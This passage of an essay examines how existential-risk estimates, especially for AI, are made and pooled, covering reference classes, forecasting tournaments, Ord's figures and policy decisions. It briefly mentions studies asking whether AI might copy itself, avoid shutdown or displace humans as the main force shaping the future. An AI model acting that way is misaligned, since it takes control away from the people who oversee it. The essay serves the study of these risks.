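A forecaster who can't choose one class can average several. Freitas-Groff starts from equal weights, reduces them for classes that largely repeat one another, and sometimes gives more weight to a class that seems much more relevant. His weights on five classes for AI give an arithmetic mean of 3.75% and a geometric mean of 0.032%, while equal weights would give 2.6% and about 0.09%. His weights raise the arithmetic mean and lower the geometric mean because the two classes he favours, displaced species and known extinction threats, are the highest and the lowest of the five by arithmetic mean.

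Consider two classes for extinction over the next century, humanity's long survival (0.05%) and threatening inventions (11%). Their arithmetic mean is 5.5%. For the geometric mean of odds, we convert each probability p to odds, p/(1−p), multiply the two and take the square root:

√(0.0005 × 0.124) ≈ 0.0079

Converted back, this is a probability of 0.78%, about a seventh of the arithmetic mean.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, defends the arithmetic mean. If exactly one of several models is right and we don't know which, the average of their probabilities is the correct answer. The geometric mean of odds can also produce probabilities that don't add to one when they should. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. Pooling their odds this way gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total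 of 97.5%. A forecaster who pooled estimates of extinction risk from AI, disease and war separately could likewise get a different total from one who pooled estimates of the combined risk. Rescaling the results fixes the sum, but then the probability of A depends on whether anyone also asked about B and C.

The main argument for the geometric mean of odds is its past accuracy. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. On 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean's average squared error was 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. Giving recent forecasts more weight made a larger difference than the choice of mean. When old and recent forecasts counted equally, the geometric mean's error was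 0.130.

A commenter on the essay gave a plausible reason for the geometric mean's success. In a simulation where experts watched the same events but stopped at different times, those who watched longest tended to give the most extreme forecasts. The geometric mean did better because it gives extreme forecasts more influence. But the risk of extinction from asteroids is low for reasons unrelated to how much anyone knows about AI. Reference classes are more like rival models than experts with different amounts of information, so the arithmetic mean seems the better default for them.

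Ord also often prefers the arithmetic mean when the result will guide a decision. He imagines two surveyors inspecting a holiday flat, one of whom gives a 50% chance that it will collapse tonight and the other 1 in 10 trillion. The geometric mean is about 1 in 3 million, which makes the flat seem safe, but nobody should sleep there. However, one bad high estimate can dominate the arithmetic mean. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 100. A forecaster who uses the arithmetic mean should therefore discard poor reference classes before averaging, especially those with high figures.

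Neither mean is right if the classes provide independent evidence. Suppose we start at 50%, and two pieces of evidence would each lower the probability to 25%. Together they lower it to 10%. If we start at 10% and each would raise it to 25%, together they raise it to 50%. The forecaster therefore needs a starting probability to combine the classes, but the classes were supposed to provide that probability.

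How far the estimates differ also depends on the period they cover. Suppose one class gives a yearly extinction risk of 1%, another gives 0.01%, and we think each equally likely to be right. Averaging the yearly risks and applying that average over 1,000 years gives a 99% chance of extinction. Working out the 1,000-year risk under each class and then averaging gives 55%. The second calculation is correct, because every century without extinction would be evidence for the lower rate. Over a single century, the error is smaller, with the first calculation giving 40% instead of 32%.

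### Averaging over definitions of a trial

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson developed a method that addresses the prior, the start date and the unit of counting together. He used it in 2021 to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. The forecast is old, but the method applies to any event that hasn't happened yet.

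He treats each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial that failed to produce AGI. Laplace's rule then gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson objects that the rule assumes a 50% chance of success on the first trial, which is far too high. He replaces this with a first-trial probability of 1/X, chosen by looking at classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. In the simplest version of his method, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials, after n failures, is

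m/(n + m + X − 1)

With X = 2 this is Laplace's formula. With X = 300, it gives 4% by 2036.

He then changes the trial from a calendar year to a fixed percentage increase in either the total years of work by AI researchers or the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. Both were growing fast, so many trials would take place before 2036, and his central estimates rise to 8% and 15%, respectively. To combine the three definitions, he gives each a starting weight of 30% and puts the last 10% on AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight towards the options under which the lack of AGI so far was least surprising. The result is 8%, and other inputs he finds plausible give a range of 1% to 18%.

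The same steps apply to the dispute over when to start humanity's record. A forecaster in 1945 might give equal weight to two views. One is that the long record still applies, in which case Laplace's rule gives 0.05% per century. The other is that a new era has begun, with a first-trial probability of 1/X per year. The 81 years since then without a catastrophe change both the new-era estimate and the weight on it.

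| First-trial probability | New era, before any record | New era, after 81 clear years | Average with the long record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 99% | 55% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 36% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.1% | 8.5% | 4.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99% | 0.98% | 0.5% |

With Laplace's prior, humanity had only a 1 in 82 chance of surviving until now under the new-era view, so that view loses nearly all its weight. A lower first-trial probability makes survival less surprising, so the view keeps more weight and the average is higher. Averaging the views this way is better than choosing between 0.05% and 55%, because it takes into account that the 55% came from a prior under which our survival so far was very unlikely. But the last two rows differ eightfold, and 81 years without extinction is not enough evidence to determine which is right.

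Davidson could use earlier technologies to choose a first-trial probability for AGI, though he calls the choice highly subjective. Forecasters of extinction have no similar set of dangerous new eras to use, so they must again choose a class. A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, objected that a "first trial" is not clear-cut and has no sensible probability. The objection is stronger for extinction. In 1945 one country had a few atomic bombs, so the danger that year is weak evidence of the danger in later years.

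### The dispute over the outside view

All these methods assume that base rates are a good starting point. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management researcher Dan Lovallo argued for this in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They found that people tend to treat each problem as unique and base their predictions on plans and scenarios instead of statistics about similar cases, which makes them too optimistic. They wrote that the outside view, which uses those statistics, is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate" when both approaches are applied with equal skill.

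Their argument is about decision-makers in organisations who have their own plans. It applies well to a company that trusts its own plan for making AI safe. It is less clear whether someone imagining how humanity might end would underestimate or overestimate the risk, since a detailed scenario can also make a disaster seem too likely.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting tournaments, found that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it for the details of the case. Asteroids show how this can work for a global catastrophe. In Freitas-Groff's list of Ord's estimates, the chance that an asteroid over 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth is about 1 in 1.5 million in an average year, but only 1 in 150 million in a year of this century. The estimate falls a hundredfold because astronomers have tracked nearly all the nearby asteroids of that size and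 found none on course to hit us. Forecasters have no measurements this good for adjusting a base rate for AI or engineered disease.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people end discussions by picking a reference class, declaring that the outside view is best, and refusing to hear about details. He accepts that the outside view works when there are a dozen past cases that differ from the new one no more than they differ from each other, as with predicting how long Christmas shopping will take. For predictions 20 years ahead, he thinks picking one class out of a hundred amounts to assuming the conclusion.

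In an online exchange, another writer answered with examples of long-range forecasts that would have succeeded. People feared running out of coal in the 1890s and food in the 1960s, but a forecaster who looked only at earlier 20-year periods would have rightly expected the economy to keep growing at 2–3% a year. Yudkowsky replied that these examples might be selective, and listed nuclear weapons, powered flight and the moon landing, which people could have dismissed because nothing like them had happened before. The other writer said none of these had changed the long-run trend in growth. Both sides chose their own examples, so the exchange illustrates the problem that critics call "reference class tennis".

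Freitas-Groff agrees that a base rate should only begin a discussion, and finds the charge of "reference class tennis" "informative but not all that damning". He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows what someone must believe to reach a high or low estimate. This is a good defence of listing the classes, but it doesn't provide a way to weight them.

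By Yudkowsky's condition, the asteroid record deserves much more trust as a reference class than the megafauna record. A future large asteroid will probably resemble past ones about as closely as they resembled each other. But mammoths and giant kangaroos, as animals hunted by people, resemble each other far more than either resembles an industrial civilisation facing AI.

Reference class tennis does less harm when all the classes support the same conclusion. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) examines the US claim before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 4% of countries had nuclear weapons, 13% had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and 17% of countries in the Middle East did. Policymakers treated the claim as certain, so any of these rates was a reason for doubt, even though they differ fourfold. A critic could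 have chosen the class of countries that had already used chemical weapons, as Iraq had in the 1980s, and would probably have found a higher rate. For extinction, the rates differ by far more than fourfold between classes, so a forecaster can find a class to support almost any view.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* that the meaning of "outside view" has expanded too much, and he recommends more precise terms. People now use the phrase for deferring to experts, extending trends and distrusting strange claims, as well as for counting similar cases. Evidence that one of these practices works isn't necessarily evidence that the others do.

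### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

The best evidence that using base rates improves forecasts comes from tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Between 2011 and 2015, Chang and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to a control group or to training in probabilistic reasoning, which covered finding plausible reference classes along with other skills. The training took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6% to 11%, but the researchers did not isolate which part helped.

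People who said they used comparison classes more often made better forecasts, but Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, call this evidence "far from decisive" because it relied on self-reports. They instead trained a program to detect comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations. On whether North Korea would launch a missile in the summer of 2019, for example, one forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another used a comparison class, noting that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. Top forecasters and people who had received training used comparison classes more often. This supports the practice but doesn't prove that it improved their forecasts, because top forecasters also differ in other ways, such as how well they weigh opposing arguments.

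The results of these tournaments also partly rebut the charge of "reference class tennis". Any political question belongs to many classes, yet forecasters trained to look for a reference class still did better overall. So people can often choose classes sensibly when the question resembles those in the tournaments.

Questions about extinction are much less like the questions in forecasting tournaments. Tournament questions lasted from several weeks to about a year, and 279 of the 399 in one 2019 tournament were about politics or international relations. The questions closest to a catastrophe asked whether an earthquake of at least magnitude 8.5 would strike, or whether a serious nuclear accident would occur, within a few months. Both have happened before, so forecasters could count past cases. They also learned the answers, so they could improve with practice.

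Another limitation is that the tournaments used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. If the event in a yes-or-no question doesn't happen, a forecast of p scores 2p². A forecast of 1% scores 0.0002 and a forecast of 0.01% scores 0.00000002, a negligible difference on a scale from 0 to 2, even though the two differ a hundredfold as estimates of extinction risk over a century. A forecaster could improve their tournament score by 10% without getting better at telling such small risks apart.

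Forecasters could test this skill on rare events that have precedents. If they gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happened, the rule of three would suggest that their figure was too high. They would need about 30,000 events to check a 0.01% forecast in the same way.

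## Whether the spread discredits headline figures

No forecaster will ever have 30,000 comparable events to check an extinction risk of 0.01% against. People publish such figures anyway, and some of them choose careers and donations partly because of the numbers. Ord's total of 1 in 6, from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, combines separate estimates for each hazard over the next hundred years, some of which have much more evidence behind them than others.

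### Record and judgement in Ord's estimates

| Hazard | Ord's estimate | What mainly supports it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that doesn't share human goals | 1 in 10 | Judgement |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Judgement |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 | Judgement |
| Other dangers from human activity, such as nanotechnology or permanent tyranny | 1 in 50 | Judgement |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Near misses, plus judgement about what would follow |
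| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Climate models, plus judgement about what would follow |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Judgement |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Past plagues |
| Asteroids, eruptions and other natural causes | 1 in 10,000 | Fossils, astronomy and humanity's survival |

If the nine risks are independent, they combine to about 18%, close to Ord's rounded total of 1 in 6. Without the first four rows, the total would be about 0.3%. Estimates based on fossils, past plagues and nuclear near misses therefore contribute very little to Ord's total, and better records of them would barely change it.

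Ord warns readers not to treat the numbers as completely objective or precise. He says they show the right order of magnitude, and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The total would be about 6% if all nine estimates were three times too high and about 47% if all were three times too low.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an online essay by Michael Aird, suggests that even this range is too narrow for most of the hazards. The nuclear estimates worked out earlier support Aird's doubt, since only three of the nine fall within a factor of 3 of Ord's figure (0.03% to 0.3%). Aird also found it unclear whether the AI figure covers only systems that pursue their own goals, or also systems that obey a malicious owner, make catastrophic mistakes or destabilise relations between nuclear powers.

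Many sources rely on judgement, as Ord does. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of the 66 sources they reviewed relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to specific models, data or analytical arguments. This included every source on AI. Beard and colleagues add that a few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, but that few people who publish such opinions seem to have had this training.

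### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough attempt to collect such judgements is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the answers, so for long-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting what others would say.

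In the overall results given in the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The tournament counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters.

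A summary by Hadshar and the institute compares the superforecasters' median estimates for each hazard with Ord's. Ord's should be somewhat higher, because they cover the period to 2120 and include permanent collapses that leave survivors.

| Hazard | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Ord's estimate divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 330 |
| AI | 0.38% | 26 |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 6 |
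| Other natural causes | 0.0043% | 2.3 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 1.4 |
| All causes | 1% | 17 |

The gaps are largest for AI and engineered pathogens, where the record provides the least evidence. The close match on nuclear war may be partly luck, since the tournament's nuclear experts gave 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' figure.

The superforecasters' answers for separate hazards add up to less than 0.5%, but their answer for all causes is 1%. They may have left room for dangers the tournament didn't ask about, as Ord did. The gap may also come from combining medians. Beard and colleagues point out that multiplying a group's median chance of superhuman AI by its median chance that such AI kills everyone can give a very different result from asking the group for the overall risk.

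Several findings suggest that the answers depended heavily on participants' general outlook. People who rated the risk from AI as high also tended to rate the risks from disease and nuclear weapons as high. Four months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants weighed evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less so if they sought evidence that confirmed their views. Those most worried about AI were extreme in their long-range forecasts but not their short-range ones.

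The form of the question can matter even more. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave extinction risks about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. Experts and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but the tournament didn't measure it.

More recent surveys mostly ask about smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts estimated the chance that an AI-caused catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median was 2% if AI progress until 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Giving a median for each case is a more useful way to report disagreement than giving a single figure, because by 2030 everyone will know roughly which case applies.

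*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 AI experts on 24 kinds of risk after three rounds of questions. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), they judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to become catastrophic within five years. Here a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so these estimates can't be converted into a probability of extinction.

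### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on any of these figures. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and that nobody can give one for a particular probability of extinction from AI. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise.

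A forecaster might justify a probability by pointing to past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a single correct reference class, but past cases are a better guide to some events than to others. They suggest that the choice of data might change an estimate for car accidents by 20%. For AI, they think that extinct animals and the Industrial Revolution provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superhuman AI or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused are no better a guide. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal expects that a curve fitted to those deaths would give a very low risk of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to current technology.

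A forecaster might instead deduce the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and physics relates an asteroid's size to the damage it does. No comparable theory covers technological progress or how governments respond to it.

That leaves personal judgement, where Narayanan and Kapoor point to the spread within the tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and a quarter at 0.25% or less. Among superforecasters, a quarter put it at 1% or more, and the bottom quarter gave figures too close to zero to see on the graph. Narayanan and Kapoor found that participants' written reasons contained few quantitative models and much ordinary speculation, such as whether an AI would cool the planet to make computers run faster.

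### Two forecasters and a hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. This is their reply to someone who can't explain a forecast but might still point to a good track record. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

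F is the better forecaster, but only about one event in 100 has a true probability below 1%, and G loses little even on those. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, G's average loss on an event with true probability p is

p ln(p/0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.99)

This averages about 0.0025 over values of p between 0 and 1%. Only 1% of events fall in that range, so G's average loss over all events is about 0.000025.

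Luck affects the scores far more than this. Narayanan and Kapoor take the variance of a single score to be about 0.1, so the average of N scores typically strays from its true value by √(0.1/N). That falls to 0.000025 only when N reaches

0.1 / 0.000025² ≈ 160 million

which agrees with their answer of roughly a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, they find that it would take about a trillion. They conclude that a habit of overestimating small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

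That conclusion is too strong, because in their example F and G forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, luck affects them almost equally and mostly cancels out, so only the events on which they disagree matter. About 110,000 forecasts would then give F a 95% chance of beating G under the logarithmic score. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 would be enough, which a well-funded tournament could manage.

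A forecaster who passed such a test would have shown skill at judging rare events that do sometimes happen, such as large earthquakes or coups. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more convincingly that this skill might not carry over to extinction. They compare such a forecaster to someone who has called many elections correctly and then predicts that aliens will land within a year.

### Hickman's reply

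Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament and later for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves refer to policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", but readers will interpret that word in very different ways, and a number would make the claim clear enough to dispute.

Hickman also values how forecasts change with events. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They gave 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February. Commentators had published confident articles on both sides before Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for numerical forecasts in general, but wars have happened before, and the forecasters learned the outcome within months.

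Her example about AI shows another advantage of numbers, though perhaps not the one she intended. One person puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in a million and another at 10%. Both consider an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first gives the attack a 1% chance and, if it happened, would raise the extinction estimate to 1 in 1,000. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise the estimate only to 10.2%.

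The first person's numbers contradict each other. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction, gives a total risk of at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. To be consistent with that original 1 in a million, the first person's estimate after an attack could rise to 1 in 10,000 at most. Someone who had said only that the risk was tiny and that an attack would be worrying would never have noticed the problem. But consistency is a weak test, because the second person's numbers are consistent and still no better supported.

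### Doubts about the low figures

A lack of evidence that the risk of extinction from AI is 10% does not show that it is 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor list reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, including that people worried about AI are more likely to study it. They set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate it, arguing that the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions. Yet they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

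They also make a rough estimate of their own. When Lina Khan, the head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist for putting the risk at 15%, they commented that this was about a thousand times what they would call optimistic. That implies a figure of about 0.015%, which has no more basis in a reference class than Khan's.

The tournament's first results also count against treating the superforecasters' low figures as the safe choice. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions whose answers are now known. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average chance of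 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

This doesn't show that the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk were right. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was unrelated to how much extinction risk people expected. Participants who were best at predicting others' answers did give lower risks. But the superforecasters' advantage at this came from predicting other superforecasters, and they may simply have known that group better.

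Very low figures are also fragile because the arguments behind them may be wrong, a point Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made about collider safety. Of the AI estimates that Hadshar lists for 2100 or later, the lowest is 0.0005%. If there is a 1% chance that the argument for it is wrong, and the risk would then be the AI experts' 3%, the total is about 0.03%, or 60 times higher. A 1% chance of error would hardly change a 20% estimate. It would fall by half only if there were about an even chance that its argument was worthless.

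### Whether evidence short of a catastrophe can settle the matter

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an online essay from 2026, makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on forecasters' biases. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks would give it about the same value on the available evidence. The chance of an asteroid impact is canonical because new observations of orbits lead everyone towards the same answer. The essay argues that the chance of extinction from AI is not canonical, and that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power couldn't make it canonical.

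The argument starts from Bayes' rule:

new odds between two models = old odds × (chance of the evidence under one model / chance under the other)

If a pessimistic and an optimistic model both predict that nothing terrible will have happened so far, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The 81 years since 1945 present the same difficulty, because they only slightly favour a yearly extinction risk of 1 in a million over one of 1 in 1,000.

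A thousand years of safe AI would be evidence against a pessimistic model unless the model's predicted date for the disaster kept getting later, so the essay is wrong to claim in general that such a record wouldn't help. If one model gives a 20% risk in every century and another gives 0.12%, the chances of ten centuries without a disaster are about 11% and 99%, so the record would favour the second model by about nine to one.

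We can tell models apart much sooner if they disagree about lesser events. Suppose we give equal weight to the 20% model and the 0.12% model, so that our estimate for the century is about 10%, and that the chance of some warning sign by 2030 is 80% under the first model and 20% under the second. Even if no catastrophe has occurred by then, seeing the sign would raise the first model's weight to 80% and our estimate to 16%, while not seeing it would lower the estimate to about 4%.

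The essay allows for this by recommending that rival camps agree in advance on observable events that would come before a catastrophe, and on which way each event should move their estimates. They need to agree on the direction because the same event can move people's estimates in opposite directions. If an AI finds many serious software flaws, for example, one person may conclude that its abilities are growing faster than our control of it, while another may expect the scare to bring regulation that makes later systems safer.

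A study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues shows how hard such events are to find. In 2023 they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and asked them to look for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. After eight weeks, the groups' median estimates of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

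This seems to be because the two sides expect similar things in the near term. In the institute's 2026 survey, experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%. Such an event would therefore be almost no evidence of which group has the better model.

They did disagree about AI progress, and there the evidence was informative. Four results on mathematics and other benchmarks clearly favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters'. The odds would be about 65 to one if the results were independent, but all four reflect the same general progress. But both groups in the 2023 study already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, giving this median probabilities of 88% and 90%. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, and how soon. The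 worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

So the essay's claim is wrong as a general rule but close to the truth about most of the evidence that people have proposed collecting before 2030. It also raises a problem of definition for Ord's figures, which include permanent losses short of extinction. Nobody can confirm that a loss is permanent after any finite time. Rosenberg and colleagues counted a collapse as unrecoverable if it lasted a million years, but another cut-off would define a different event with a different probability. Extinction doesn't have this difficulty, which is a good reason to estimate it separately.

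### Four ways to treat the figures

Narayanan and Kapoor would stop using the numbers in policy and adopt measures that help across a range of possible risk levels, including a negligible one. This avoids false precision and works well where such measures exist. The reader who objected to their confidence also asked whether the measures shouldn't be good enough if the risk is high, and checking that requires some idea of how high it might be.

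A range reflects what is known more faithfully than a single figure. The essay on non-canonical probabilities favours ranges, using an idea from economics that data may confine a quantity to an interval without identifying a point inside it. But the endpoints depend on how the range is constructed. An interval from 0.12% to 20%, for example, runs between two groups' medians, and individual members gave figures outside it. A range also doesn't settle a decision when the right choice differs between its two ends.

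Others keep point estimates and treat them as betting odds, the terms on which a person would be willing to gamble. Anyone who wants to compare the expected benefits of two policies needs such a number. But bets normally discipline forecasters because the loser pays, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), by the tournament's designers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, identified slow feedback as one reason why ordinary tournaments suit the subject poorly. The millionfold difference between answers given as odds and answers given as percentages also suggests that many people have no settled betting odds. And as Hájek argued about degrees of belief in general, if a number isn't tied to any frequency, it is unclear why anyone else should act on it.

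Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, asks only whether a risk is large enough to need attention. He holds that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He takes his standard from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one per 10 million flights. He regards this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the human species.

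Every AI estimate discussed here exceeds that limit, except the superforecaster estimates that are too close to zero to read. Even the 0.0005% estimate is 50 times the limit. The comparison is loose because a flight lasts hours and the estimates cover decades, but the gap is wide enough that most of the estimates might still exceed the limit if a better unit were used.

Price answers the objection that AI has no objective probabilities by saying that engineers often lack them too. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Another objection is that a low enough bar would forbid almost anything, because someone can always describe a remote way for it to end the world. Price concedes this and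 says that we must rely on experts to tell serious warnings from fanciful ones. He adds that leading AI scientists give figures that are far from tiny.

Price, like Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks one side carries a heavier burden of proof, but they disagree about which. Price borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing one does so much harm, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price wants to handle AI risk as the emergency room would. Narayanan and Kapoor treat a restriction on AI more like a conviction. Both positions can be right, because investigating a danger is much less burdensome than banning a technology, so a probability high enough to justify an investigation may not justify a ban.

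### Two decisions

An invented example shows how much the spread matters in each case. Suppose a $1 billion research programme would reduce the risk of extinction from AI by a hundredth, so that a 10% risk would become 9.9%. Suppose also that a ten-year pause in AI development would reduce the risk by a quarter but delay medical advances that would have saved 20 million people. The table counts only the 8 billion people alive now and treats every estimate as a risk of extinction.

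| Risk of extinction from AI | Deaths the research prevents | Cost per death prevented | Deaths the pause prevents | Does the pause save more than 20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005% (lowest listed by Hadshar for 2100 or later) | 400 | $2.5 million | 10,000 | No |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 304,000 | $3,300 | 7.6 million | No |
| 3% (AI experts) | 2.4 million | $420 | 60 million | Yes |
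| 20% (worried group, 2023) | 16 million | $63 | 400 million | Yes |

US government agencies typically accept costs of about $10 million to prevent one death. By that standard, the research is worth funding in every row, although the estimates differ by a factor of 40,000. This assumes the research works. If it might speed up dangerous technology instead, no estimate of the overall risk would be enough to decide whether to fund it.

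The tournament's superforecasters and experts similarly agreed on priorities, although their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI differed eightfold. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave the largest share to AI. A sceptic in the 2023 study also said that a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die called for the same policy as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high".

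How to divide a fixed budget between hazards depends on more than their size. Elga and colleagues (2025), in the journal *Cognition*, tested people on a task in which the chance of surviving every hazard is the product, over all of them, of

s + a × v

where s is the chance of surviving a hazard with no spending, a is how much the whole budget would add to that chance, and v is the share of the budget it receives. When every s is close to 1, the best use of the next dollar depends almost entirely on a. If the whole budget could halve a 0.074% risk from nuclear war but remove only a twentieth of a 0.38% risk from AI, the nuclear spending would do about twice as much good. The level of a risk then matters mainly as a limit on how much anyone can reduce it.

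The pause is different because it becomes worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 1%. According to the essay, Bostrom's recent paper on the timing of superhuman AI handles such cases by working out the best course for every risk from 1% to 99% instead of choosing one figure. This shows which beliefs would justify which policy, but a government must still act on one of those beliefs. In this example, it would need to know only whether the risk is above 1%, and the superforecasters' median and the AI experts' median are on opposite sides of that figure.
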